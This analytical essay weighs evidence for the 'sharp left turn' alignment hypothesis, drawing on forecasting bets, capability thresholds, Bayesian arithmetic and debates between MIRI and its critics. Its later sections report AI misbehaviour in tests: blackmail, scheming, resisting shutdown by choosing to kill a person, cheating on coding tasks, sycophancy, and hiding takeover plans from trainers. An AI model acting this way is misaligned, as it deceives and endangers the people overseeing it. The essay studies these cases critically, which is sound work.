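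Much of this surprising progress came in steps. By early 2022, an OpenAI theorem prover had solved two Olympiad problems. Google's AlphaProof solved four out of six in 2024, enough for a silver medal, and AI systems reached gold a year later. Yudkowsky won the bet, but the gold medal came about roughly as a believer in gradual progress would expect, only sooner. Someone could also call the whole climb from 2022 to 2025 a jump, since the bet didn't specify how fast progress had to be to count as one. The result is clearer evidence for shorter timelines than for sudden leaps.

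A more basic limitation is that the bet concerned capabilities and did not test the sharp left turn's claim about alignment. A model's score in a mathematics contest is about equally probable whether or not its training to accept shutdown would survive a large gain in ability. The gold-medal score might raise someone's estimate that capabilities will leap, but it gives them no reason to think that alignment would fail to keep up.

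The bet's result could still be indirect evidence about alignment if people who judge capabilities well tend to judge alignment well too, but a single yes-or-no result about school mathematics is weak evidence. A bet on alignment itself would have to be about behaviour, such as whether a model trained to accept correction in easy tasks still accepts it in harder and unfamiliar ones. None of the quantities Christiano listed measured anything like this.

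### What counts as a forecasting record

The argument about predictions resumed in May 2022, when DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. Metaculus users reacted by predicting that a weak form of AGI would arrive sooner than they had previously forecast. Yudkowsky mocked them for updating in a direction he said had been obvious for years. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) objected that Yudkowsky was taking credit for forecasts nobody could check, and compared him to a financial pundit who always warns of trouble and claims success whenever the market falls.

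Jotto999 sets four conditions for a forecasting record. The forecaster must publish the predictions in advance, word them clearly enough that people agree on whether each event happened, give probabilities so that others can check whether events rated 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and make enough predictions to rule out luck and selective reporting. The Olympiad bet was published in advance and included probabilities. Its terms were mostly clear, despite the confusion over dates, but one bet is too few to rule out luck or selective reporting.

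Yudkowsky has also bet $100 with the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that the world will be destroyed by 2030. Jotto999 credited him for this but accepted a commenter's point that the bet reveals very little about Yudkowsky's beliefs. A pessimist can spend the winnings from such a bet only if the optimist pays in advance, which makes the bet something like a loan.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI progress, thought Jotto999's post was unfair. He objected that Yudkowsky hadn't literally claimed to have a great record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied" in response. Kokotajlo agreed that Yudkowsky barely had a record at all, but thought he was right about Gato, because DeepMind had built it from components that researchers had already published. On this view, a person can be right about one question, for reasons they can explain, without having shown general skill at forecasting.

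Instead of a scored record of predictions, Yudkowsky had offered his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which he believed he had done better. Commenters tried to judge who had been right. Hanson had expected AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing, and language models proved him wrong. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had been right to expect general methods to beat specialized ones. But the debate was largely about whether a small group could suddenly take over the world with AI, and by 2022 the leading projects cost billions and were still growing.

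Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, doubted that last point and predicted that teams of about ten would go on producing leading systems. Ten months later another user counted nearly 300 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against him and said he had been moving away from the idea anyway, though he still expected small groups to stay close behind. His forecast was loose but clear enough for evidence to count against it. The Hanson debate is harder to score because each side can choose which of its many claims mattered most.

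### Predicting the outcome but not the path

Yudkowsky's defenders object to this kind of scoring because a long-run outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. One of them compared Yudkowsky's position to using physics to predict that people will someday send a probe to the Moon, which is easier than predicting the year or what rockets will be able to do in five years. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, saw no reason why confidence in a hard takeoff should require unusual forecasts about AI in the next few years.

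Jotto999 had anticipated part of this reply. Perhaps nobody can forecast AI better than chance over thirty years, but anyone who can is more likely to be among the people whose three-year forecasts are well calibrated. This is a sensible way to choose between forecasters when nothing else is known about them. It doesn't show that a particular argument about the long run is wrong, because someone who is bad at predicting next year's test scores can still make a good argument.

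The defence is certainly right about some things, such as roulette, where nobody can predict the next spin but the casino is almost certain to profit eventually. On a European wheel, 18 of the 37 pockets are red, so the casino has a small advantage whenever a customer bets on red. It is ahead only about 57% of the time after 100 equal bets, but more than 99% of the time after 10,000.

This works because the same small advantage operates on every spin, and nothing the customers do can remove it. A sceptic can also check for the advantage along the way by counting the pockets, looking at the accounts of other casinos, or totalling the results of several thousand spins. The physics in the Moon example had similar support, since people could measure gravity and the energy in rocket fuel long before anyone built a large enough rocket.

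Yudkowsky has made at least one forecast of this kind about AI. In the 2021 discussions, he guessed that a network the size of GPT-3 could translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, if somebody found the right way to train it. He declined to say when, since people might find the method the following year or overlook it for twenty. Building such a translator would confirm the guess, so it was testable even without a date. But it didn't distinguish his view from Christiano's, because Christiano thought it unsurprising that a network of that size could translate well.

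For the sharp left turn, the defence that an outcome can be predicted without predicting the path has to cover both how far capabilities advance and whether alignment holds. It is fairly convincing for capabilities. Many companies are trying to make AI more capable and have many ways to do it, so someone can expect them to get very far without knowing which way will work. But whether alignment holds may depend on what researchers learn along the way, so proponents have to show that no correction people are likely to make would change the result. Soares's attractor argument is meant to give a reason to believe this, but the difficulty of forecasting AI progress gives none.

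The defence also limits the evidence Yudkowsky can claim for his theory. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, complained that Yudkowsky's models don't seem to constrain what he expects to see from one moment to the next. If so, what happens in those moments can't support the models either. Christiano made the same point during the search for bets, arguing that if their two methods agree about everything before the end, neither can have the better record, and Yudkowsky should stop citing AlphaGo and GPT-3 against him. Yudkowsky answered that he could notice other people's surprise without having a rival forecast ready. He can, but their surprise only counts against their confidence and doesn't support his own theory.

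Proponents could look for a trend across many models, even if nobody can predict how any one of them will behave. If training to accept correction carries over to new situations less well than ability does, and the gap tends to widen as models improve, the widening should show up on average. A consistent widening would support the claim that alignment eventually breaks, and a consistent narrowing would count against it. This assumes that whatever eventually breaks alignment is already at work in weaker systems. If it begins only above some level of capability, results from weaker systems could look reassuring even if alignment would fail later.

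## Predictions that apply only beyond a capability threshold

Proponents of the sharp left turn predict trouble beyond some critical threshold of capability and fairly ordinary progress before it. Good behaviour by today's systems is therefore weak evidence against the prediction, which doesn't apply to them yet. A shopkeeper has the same difficulty with a cashier who would steal only if the till held enough to retire on. Years of honestly handling fifty pounds would be some evidence that the cashier is trustworthy, since many thieves are impatient or misjudge their chances, but a poor guide to what the cashier would do with a million.

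### Soares's footnote

In a footnote to his June 2022 post, Soares imagines a reader asking whether his view is unfalsifiable, and whether he will keep believing that alignment is hard even as evidence arrives that it is easy. He replies that a language model learning to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions is not much evidence either way. He says he doesn't plan to ignore evidence. He is naming in advance some results that he wouldn't count against his view, partly so he can point back to the footnote when people crow about them and ask him to update.

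He then admits that his model has an "inconvenient property": people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because everyone has already seen most of the evidence that he expects to give advance warning.

Soares also lists what could change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model. AI passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might also persuade him, but he calls these thresholds ephemeral and only hopes to know them when he sees them. A full superintelligence that hadn't taken the turn would convince him, though too late to affect what he works on. In another footnote, he predicts that AI systems will improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security.

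Soares deserves some credit for writing this five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because nobody could accuse him of inventing the excuse after chatbots became more polite and obedient. But he is specific about the result he refuses to count and says almost nothing about the thresholds that might change his mind, so nobody else can tell whether AI has already passed one. Technical understanding is a better condition because other people could check it. If researchers could explain how training gives a network its goals, and the explanation implied that goals carry over to new situations as well as abilities do, his argument would fail without anyone having to build a dangerous system.

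His remark about sceptics also applies to believers. If nearly all the useful evidence is already available, believers have little reason to expect anything to change their minds except a superintelligence that turns out to be safe.

### Three places to draw the line

In 2022, Soares defined the threshold as a level of generality. In their 2025 book, he and Yudkowsky define it by how powerful the AI is, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote at length. Before this threshold, which the book calls the gap, an AI can't kill everyone or resist its developers' attempts to change its goals. After the gap, a superintelligence must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas must work after it on the first try.

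If AI ever becomes able to defeat humanity, there must be a gap of this kind, however slowly AI crosses it. But the gap alone doesn't imply any change inside the system. An honest cashier is still honest on the day the till fills up. Soares argued in 2022 that something does change, because a system that learns to reason well enough finds reasons to resist shutdown that it couldn't see before. Without a claim like this, the gap means that a mistake would be fatal but gives no reason to expect one.

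Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, distinguishes large language models from the systems behind the traditional worry, which resemble people in being able to model the world, make secret plans and act on them. Optimists had argued that language models don't do these things and that their training would never produce such abilities. Ruthenis agrees, and takes this as a sign that language models aren't on the way to AGI. On this view, although both kinds of system are called AI, studying one reveals little about the other, just as studying gorillas' brains wouldn't teach a scientist much about winning moral arguments with humans.

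Ruthenis expects that developers could make language models a thousand times larger without any risk that one would decide to end the world. But Ruthenis expects that such models will never invent whole new fields of science on their own, because the limit on their danger and the limit on their ability are "the same limit". Companies want to remove the limit on ability, so they will eventually remove the limit on danger too.

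Ruthenis imagines a researcher who correctly establishes that current models are safe and then goes on improving them. The researcher later changes the design slightly to get around a limitation, and the change also removes a property that the safety argument depended on. The researcher still thinks of the new system as a language model with a small tweak, and nobody is looking for the secret plans it makes.

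This version is easier to test than Soares's. If the two limits are the same, nobody should see a language model that does original research on its own and remains as harmless as its predecessors. Such a model wouldn't have to be superintelligent, so people could observe it while there was still time to use what they learned.

### The charge of functional unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory in the book is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing testable about the systems that come before superintelligence. Soares did predict that earlier systems would score better on measures of alignment. Those scores do little to separate his view from an optimist's, because an optimist would have predicted the same, but Ruthenis's prediction does separate the two views.

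In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also cite present-day misbehaviour, such as a model resorting to blackmail in a test, and say that it looks like what their theory predicts. If bad behaviour is more probable on their theory than on the alternative, then good behaviour must be less probable, because the probabilities of good and bad behaviour add up to one on each view. Good behaviour is then at least weak evidence against their theory. A theory that current behaviour can count against is not unfalsifiable, even in the loose sense, so this partly answers the charge.

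Barnett and colleagues compare the book's distrust of friendly chatbots to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. This is possible, but implausible without specific evidence. The comparison leaves out the capability threshold. The colleague could already poison the office, so each harmless batch is some evidence that they don't intend to. If an AI isn't yet able to kill everyone, the fact that it hasn't done so is not evidence of this kind.

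Barnett and colleagues have a better argument about what happens on the way to the threshold. Using genetic engineering to make each generation cleverer would eventually produce humans who could easily defeat everyone else. But people would have more than one try at making this safe, because they could notice problems and adjust at many intermediate stages. Microsoft is at an intermediate stage of power now, since nobody could simply switch it off but it couldn't take over the world. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to spend time in this middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They point out that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and patching them, without discovering a general solution to alignment.

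The book's supplement answers a similar objection with a comparison to dragons. If people tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, how fast the dragons grew up wouldn't matter much, because the adults would kill their masters. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. Their reply is fair, and the comparison also assumes that the dragons are unfriendly and that nothing their keepers learn while they are small can change this. But the record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Soares had predicted improvement of that kind.

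Some readers thought that the middle range might not reveal the problems that matter. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to the essay by Barnett and colleagues that certain dangerous behaviour won't appear, or will be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. People can already work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, and the commenter thought this was reason enough to worry that a future model would too, even if current ones can't. Another commenter expected a tipping point at which fighting back would suddenly become infeasible, and wanted developers to stop well before it because nobody knows where it is.

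*Alignment will happen by default*, an optimistic post, replies that current models may be too weak to take over, but they are also too weak to hide such a plan in their chain of thought (the working they write out before they answer) unless developers train them to hide it. The post says that nobody has ever seen them plan a takeover, and asks why they would suddenly start.

This is a strong argument against the idea that a system is waiting for its chance. A system has to think about waiting before it can become good at it, so there should be a period when it does this clumsily and people catch it. The argument is weaker against Soares, whose OpenMind systems have nothing to hide before the turn. On his account, we should expect clean chains of thought until then.

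### How much ten good results should count

Suppose someone thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. They expect any given model to behave well with probability 0.90 if it is true and 0.95 if it is false. These numbers are invented. One well-behaved model has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.947, and lowers the probability of the claim from 50% to 48.6%. That is close to no evidence. But if ten models behave well and the results are independent, then

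posterior odds = 1 × (0.90 / 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 0.58

which is a probability of about 37%. A hundred such results would bring it below half of one per cent. On the same numbers, a single badly behaved model doubles the odds (0.10 / 0.05), and it takes about thirteen well-behaved ones to cancel it.

How much the good results count against the claim depends on whether they are independent. Suppose they share a cause. If the claim is true, there is a 1 in 19 chance that trouble shows up early, in which case every model of the present kind misbehaves. Otherwise, the models behave as they would if the claim were false. If the claim is true, one model then behaves well with probability 18/19 × 0.95 = 0.90, the same as before. But the likelihood ratio for ten well-behaved models is now 18/19, the same as for one, so the probability of the claim stays at 48.6% however many more good results follow the first.

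So "nearly no data" is about right to the extent that the observations share a cause, and most of them do. It would be badly wrong if they were independent. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training. But all those conversations involve a fairly small number of models, which companies train in similar ways on similar text, and all of them may be below the threshold. After the first few million polite conversations with a model, a researcher would learn almost nothing from the next million about how a very different model would behave.

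Each generation of models is more capable than the last, so the threshold could lie between any two of them. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident in the claim and thinks that, if it is true, the turn is equally likely to come with any one of the next twenty generations. Ten generations then pass without it. This had a probability of 1/2 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, so their confidence should fall to 33%. But if the turn is still coming, it must come with one of the remaining ten generations, so the chance that it comes with the very next one has risen from 2.5% (1/2 × 1/20) to 3.3% (1/3 × 1/10). Someone can therefore become much less confident in the sharp left turn and still have slightly more reason to worry about the next model.

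This calculation works only because the threshold must lie within twenty generations. If proponents can always place it above the newest system, uneventful generations never count against the claim, and Barnett and colleagues are right about it.

Readers of Ruthenis's post had a similar argument without the numbers. One commenter thought that language models were significant evidence because they could have turned out much worse. Models this useful might have had to be as strongly driven by their own goals as chimpanzees are. The commenter imagined that people who fear an alien invasion capture an animal from the aliens' planet. It is as clever as a chimpanzee, but it happily follows instructions and summarizes novels. The commenter thought this should make the people worry a little less. Ruthenis compared this to a tribe that adopts a stray puppy from a technologically advanced city. The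 puppy's loyalty doesn't show that the city's rulers have no plans to wipe out the tribe. The commenter replied that the tribe already knows roughly how other humans' motives work, whereas nobody knows how future AI will work, so even a poor example helps.

The commenter has the better case here. A puppy's upbringing has nothing to do with what its city's rulers want, but the companies that build today's models will probably also build the first dangerous ones, and may reuse many of the same methods. Ruthenis conceded in the comments that the title might not have been the most accurate and that current training provides some data on how training pressures shape a network, but kept the narrower claim that the limits of today's models need not be the limits of AGI. One critic accepted that a normal chatbot's lack of catastrophic misbehaviour isn't much evidence about more powerful systems,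 but still thought that careful experiments on current models could provide a good deal of it.

### Ruthenis's conditions

When another commenter pressed Ruthenis to say what would count as evidence, Ruthenis gave a much more specific answer than Soares had. In Ruthenis's scenario, someone gives an AI a goal, such as writing a piece of analytical software, and the AI runs into an unsolved mathematical problem. It recognizes the problem instead of making up a solution, works out how to approach it, and develops new theory, dealing with further problems as they arise. It builds up several layers of new concepts, each based on the last, and uses them to write software about as good as a human programmer would have written.

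AI would have to do this often, and about as easily as GPT-4 could write a graduate-level essay. It could fail in some fields, but those would have to be exceptions. Ruthenis said that if a system of roughly the current kind could do all this and kept the safety properties of language models, that would be significant evidence against the model.

The commenter thought this was too high a bar for changing one's mind, since very few people alive could meet it without help. Another reader warned that such a strict test would make Ruthenis slow to update, because smaller successes would come first. The commenter had already suggested a simpler test, in which a person gets a language model to produce new designs and write a paper that revolutionizes some field. Ruthenis rejected it because the person would be doing the important part. With enough people to pick out the good results, even a program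 that typed at random would eventually produce important proofs.

### The conditions in December 2026

AI has since gone much further in mathematics than almost anyone expected in 2023. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow.

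Ruthenis's test depends on who did the work. Euronews' headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), credits AI, while Williams's credits the mathematician. In Alpöge's own account, as described in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude contributed much more than a random typist would, but a person still chose the direction, and Ruthenis had asked for an AI that could do this itself.

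An earlier result is more like an AI finding its own way through a research problem. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member challenged Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. An unreleased research version failed to prove it but unexpectedly made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis is that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line, and Claude improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction that do. This is only one case, however, and Ruthenis had ruled out isolated cases.

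METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, provides evidence about more routine work. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which AI succeeds about 50% of the time. That length has grown quickly. But long programming tasks don't necessarily require new mathematics, so this trend addresses only part of what Ruthenis asked for. Together, the trend and the proofs suggest that AI has come much closer to meeting the part of the test about ability in mathematics and software. They don't show that AI routinely develops new theory, or that the fields where it falls short are now the exceptions.

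The other part of the test is about safety. Ruthenis claimed that language models were safe in the sense that they did no hidden planning, and a proof about prime numbers isn't evidence for or against that. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret current models' behaviour in tests that tempt them to misbehave.

Even so, the progress in ability makes later observations more informative. Ruthenis discounted the good behaviour of language models because they couldn't do original work. To the extent that they now can, that reason no longer applies. If these models turn out to have no hidden plans, that counts against Ruthenis's view, and if they do have them, that supports it.

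A defender could avoid this by denying that today's systems are language models in the sense Ruthenis meant. One of the first commenters had foreseen the difficulty, suggesting that a model might be unable to do any serious planning in a single forward pass (the computation that produces one word or word fragment) yet do powerful research by reasoning in written language that people can read. The commenter put the chance of AI that could automate research in this way at about 15%, and another reader thought it was much higher. Ruthenis expected that getting such systems to AGI would take so much computing power that somebody would find a better design first, and had already allowed that a language model with additions might no longer be a "mere" language model. A later reviewer of the post asked what kinds of further training would stop a model from counting as one. Current models do much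 of their reasoning in written chains of thought, so whether their behaviour bears on Ruthenis's claim now depends on the answer.

### Whether anyone moved the threshold

If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, anyone who said only then that mathematics had never counted would be moving the threshold. At least one writer excluded mathematics in advance. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a 2025 post about whether language models can lead to AGI, predicts that they could basically automate formal mathematics without becoming generally intelligent. People can keep only about seven ideas in mind at once and have one lifetime to learn in. Language models can work with far more material and draw on a much wider range of known results, so they can often find an obscure theorem that fits where a person would need a new idea. The post treats inventing probability theory or quantum mechanics as a different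 kind of achievement.

The Riemann proof therefore doesn't require this author to change their view. But the post also says that language models had yet to show any ability to innovate, and its author admits to being unable to define innovation precisely. Claude's late suggestion to Alpöge might qualify, but the post is too imprecise to settle whether it does. Another sceptic about language models had said that producing new mathematical concepts would be a fairly strong sign of general intelligence, but that working through the algebra in a newly opened area would not. A reader later asked in that discussion whether AI solutions to unsolved problems had changed the sceptic's mind.

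*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* also gives rough probabilities, which make its predictions easier to check. The author puts 80% on language models being a dead end that can't even automate research on language models, 5% on their already being generally intelligent, and 5% on their automating their own improvement without ever becoming generally intelligent. The remaining 10% goes to a sudden awakening, in which models become generally intelligent and the tools for aligning them break. This scenario is very close to the strong reading of the sharp left turn. The author finds it less plausible each time developers scale up their models and it doesn't happen, which is the right way to count observations below a threshold.

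However, most of the author's worry is about designs that nobody has invented yet, and uneventful generations of language models don't reduce that worry. The author does give a loose deadline, since it seems implausible to them that finding such a design would take ten years.

The Riemann proof only slightly lowers the 80% figure, because in the dead-end scenario language models could still automate formal mathematics and large parts of software engineering, greatly speeding up research while people remain the bottleneck. But if language models began to run whole AI research projects reliably without help, the author would have to lower the figure substantially.

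Nobody can check Soares's thresholds in this way. Williams asks whether solving the Riemann hypothesis is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". If it was one of the achievements Soares had in mind, and the systems involved have not taken a sharp left turn, he might now be less confident, according to his own footnote. If it wasn't, he has no reason to change his mind. He could remove the doubt by publishing a short list of things he would be surprised to see an AI do before it took the turn.

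## How both sides have interpreted evidence from language models

If bad behaviour by a language model supports the sharp left turn, good behaviour has to count against it. Yudkowsky himself explained this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), using an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that accusers took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, but also a virtuous life, because witches try to appear good. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof of guilt. Someone who followed only one case would hear only half of this reasoning and might find it convincing.

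The rule follows from the arithmetic of probability. If H is a claim and E is an observation, then

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The left side is a person's confidence in the claim before a test. The right side averages the two levels of confidence they could have afterward, weighted by how likely each result is. Since the two sides are equal, nobody can expect a test to raise their confidence whichever way it comes out.

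Suppose someone is 50% confident that the sharp left turn claim is true. They think a new model will misbehave in some test with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Their confidence should rise to 60% if the model misbehaves and fall to 40% if it doesn't. They consider the two results equally likely, so their expected confidence after the test is still 50%.

The two changes needn't be the same size. If the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.01, misbehaviour raises the person's confidence to 91%, while good behaviour lowers it only to about 48%. The changes still balance on average because the person gives misbehaviour only a 5.5% chance. Proponents can therefore treat a case of blackmail as strong evidence and a polite conversation as very weak evidence without breaking the rule. They break it if they give the polite conversation no weight, or if they revise how probable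 a result was after seeing it.

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of something like this. They say the two predicted neither language models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, and then insisted each time that their theories had always fitted the new evidence.

### What GPT-4 showed about human values

Barnett (2023) had already made a narrower version of this complaint in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, arguing that OpenAI's GPT-4 should have made Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger more optimistic. The dispute that followed is confusing because it involves three achievements that sound alike. An AI might understand human values, in the sense that it can predict what people will approve of. Developers might have a function they can consult that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. Or an AI might be motivated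 by human values.

Barnett said that people at MIRI had expected two things to be hard to get: a function that judges how good an outcome is, and an AI motivated to act on those judgements. He said that GPT-4 made the first look much easier. A user can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and usually get a sensible judgement of whether it is good. He didn't claim that GPT-4 was motivated to act on such judgements, and he said that MIRI had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values.

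Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said MIRI had always been talking about getting values into an AI's preferences, which is harder when the values are complex because there is more to get right. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine but don't remove the obstacle to building it. Soares had likewise written that "the hard bit is in making it care". Bensinger added that instilling the right preferences is already difficult, because errors expose false beliefs but not bad preferences, and that complexity multiplies this difficulty.

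Barnett replied that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting. Another reader suggested that Yudkowsky had treated the AI's understanding and the function that developers can consult as the same thing, because he thought neither was the hard part. That seems right, and it explains why the two men made so little progress.

The older texts support part of each side's account. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, warns that a system clever enough to work out its makers' intentions won't necessarily pursue them. People, for example, know that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but they don't therefore object to contraceptives. This passage contradicts the claim that MIRI expected a superintelligence to fail to understand human wishes.

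But the same agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, and proposes that machines learn them instead. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares said that most of the critical work was in designing a good way for AI to learn values and in making sure that it then acted on them.

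Defenders often cite an essay by Bensinger about a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care. Barnett points out that this genie cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote down. It ignores only what they meant by it, so the essay is partly about how hard it is to write down the right goal.

Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares were therefore right that they had never doubted an AI would understand human values, but this doesn't answer Barnett. Soares had presented specifying values as a serious problem in its own right, and GPT-4 made at least a rough version of it look easier. Had GPT-4 followed instructions as literally as the broom, MIRI could reasonably have cited it as confirmation. Mowshowitz, who sides with MIRI on much of this, made the same point, writing that GPT-4's common sense had to be some evidence for Barnett's view, given how people would have reacted if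 GPT-4 had lacked common sense.

Mowshowitz, however, thought the evidence was weak because GPT-4 had learned to give answers that human raters would approve of after little thought. He expected that a far more capable system aiming at such approval would run into another form of the literal genie problem, in which a wish is granted as worded rather than as intended. Soares similarly objected that the hard part had always been finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", not knowing whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Barnett replied that this underrated GPT-4. Researchers could test part of this disagreement by having a system search hard for outcomes that a language model scores highly, and then asking people whether they would want them.

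Even if Barnett had won the argument completely, it would not have made much difference to a pessimist. Soares estimated that choosing something worth optimizing for was less than a fifth of the alignment problem. To take an example with invented numbers, a pessimist might give developers a 50% chance of specifying good values and, if they did, a 5% chance of getting an AI to pursue them. The overall chance of success would be 2.5%. If evidence from GPT-4 raised the first estimate to 95%, the overall chance would nearly double, to 4.75%, but failure would still be very likely.

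One reader suggested why GPT-4's knowledge might be weak evidence about motivation. As a network learns more about the world, training can more easily point it at human values, but also at every other goal. The added knowledge therefore helps only if it makes the right goal easier to reach than wrong goals that would produce the same behaviour in training. Another reader asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 was only predicting human preferences and had none of its own. This was a fair challenge, because someone who says that good behaviour can't show that an AI cares still needs evidence to claim that it doesn't.

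GPT-4 contradicted an expectation about timing. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected AI to understand language only just before AGI, too late for developers to use that ability in alignment. In 2010 a LessWrong user had called controlling Earth's destiny "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky liked this enough to say he would try to remember it. Bensinger later admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such good language ability so early, and said this had updated some of their models.

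People also disagree about what the older texts meant. Yudkowsky's essay on the hidden complexity of wishes describes someone who wants a genie to rescue their mother from a building and wishes for her to be further from its centre. Yudkowsky later added a note denying that the essay was a parable about AI. One reviewer of Barnett's post found this denial implausible. He thought that many people, himself included, had changed their minds since 2007, and that it would be better to admit it. A year later, Barnett conceded that his careless wording had contributed to the misunderstanding. He restated his point in terms of what AI does, saying that many people around 2015 had expected AI to follow flawed goals to the letter, but that language models usually do what their users mean.

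The evidence from language models has only limited bearing on the sharp left turn, which concerns whether good motives survive a leap in ability. The criticism that MIRI explains things after the fact is partly fair when applied to its account of its older work. It is wrong about Soares's footnote on moral questions, because he wrote that nine months before OpenAI released GPT-4.

### Six behaviours and the theory of alien drives

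In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares claim some evidence from language models for their own side. They argue that training gives AI "alien" drives, which only mostly coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues quote the six pieces of evidence they offer:

- Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
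- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Language models drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what their theory predicts, unlike the theory that it is easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are "distinctly human, not alien", and point out that Hitler was a real person. They think a theory of human drives explains the behaviours better, and add that such behaviour is rare.

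Both sides could be right, because they are comparing the alien-drives theory with different rivals. Suppose someone starts with 33% confidence in each of three theories, and that misbehaviour like that on the list has a probability of 0.5 if AI has alien drives, 0.6 if it has human ones, and 0.1 if AI is easy to make nice. After seeing the list, their confidence should be about 42%, 50% and 8%. The list raises the probability of alien drives, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but it raises the probability of human drives more, as Barnett and colleagues say.

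These numbers are invented, and better ones are hard to find now that everyone has seen the list. Blackmail fits Soares's argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, but it also fits a system that learned from an enormous amount of text in which people and fictional machines blackmail each other. Cheating on coding tasks might show that a model wants something odd, or that it learned to do what its developers rewarded, which was passing tests. A proponent and a critic could each have convincingly explained all six on the day they read about them.

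The theory suggests some predictions that people could have made in advance. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the worry that an AI will have strange, inhuman drives that happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training but lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or on unfamiliar inputs. A system with such drives would behave well most of the time. Its bad behaviour should occur mostly in unfamiliar situations and often look unlike anything a person would do. If an AI's drives are mostly human, its failures should resemble ordinary human failures even in unfamiliar situations.

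By this standard the list is poor evidence, because most items on it have close human parallels. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better example in jailbreaks, inputs that people design to make a model ignore its training, which they say bring out alien behaviour in current models. Barnett and colleagues don't dispute that, but they object that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence's inputs to be selected to trip it up. This is a reasonable objection to treating jailbreaks as typical, but a system can also encounter unfamiliar inputs that nobody designed, as in Byrnes's account of a system that keeps making discoveries.

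The theory of human drives needs clearer limits too. People have lied, murdered, and seized countries. If an AI did any of these things, someone could call it human behaviour, so the theory has to say what an AI with human drives would not do. Barnett and colleagues published it after all six cases, so they were also explaining evidence after the fact. Even if the theory were true, it might not be reassuring. They argue that people who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to humans. But several items on the list resemble the conduct of humans whom nobody would want to make superintelligent.

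The essay on human-like motivations separates two worries that this argument treats as one. The first is that less human-like motives are harder to predict in new situations, which makes it harder to ensure that they generalize safely. The second is the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that such motives lead to extinction. Someone can accept the first without accepting the second, and evidence for the first isn't automatically evidence for the second.

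Rare misbehavior is reassuring only if the model often had the opportunity to misbehave. If models blackmail people only when they are about to lose something and have the means to prevent it, millions of ordinary conversations won't reveal that tendency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did cheat regularly on the kind of task where cheating was possible.

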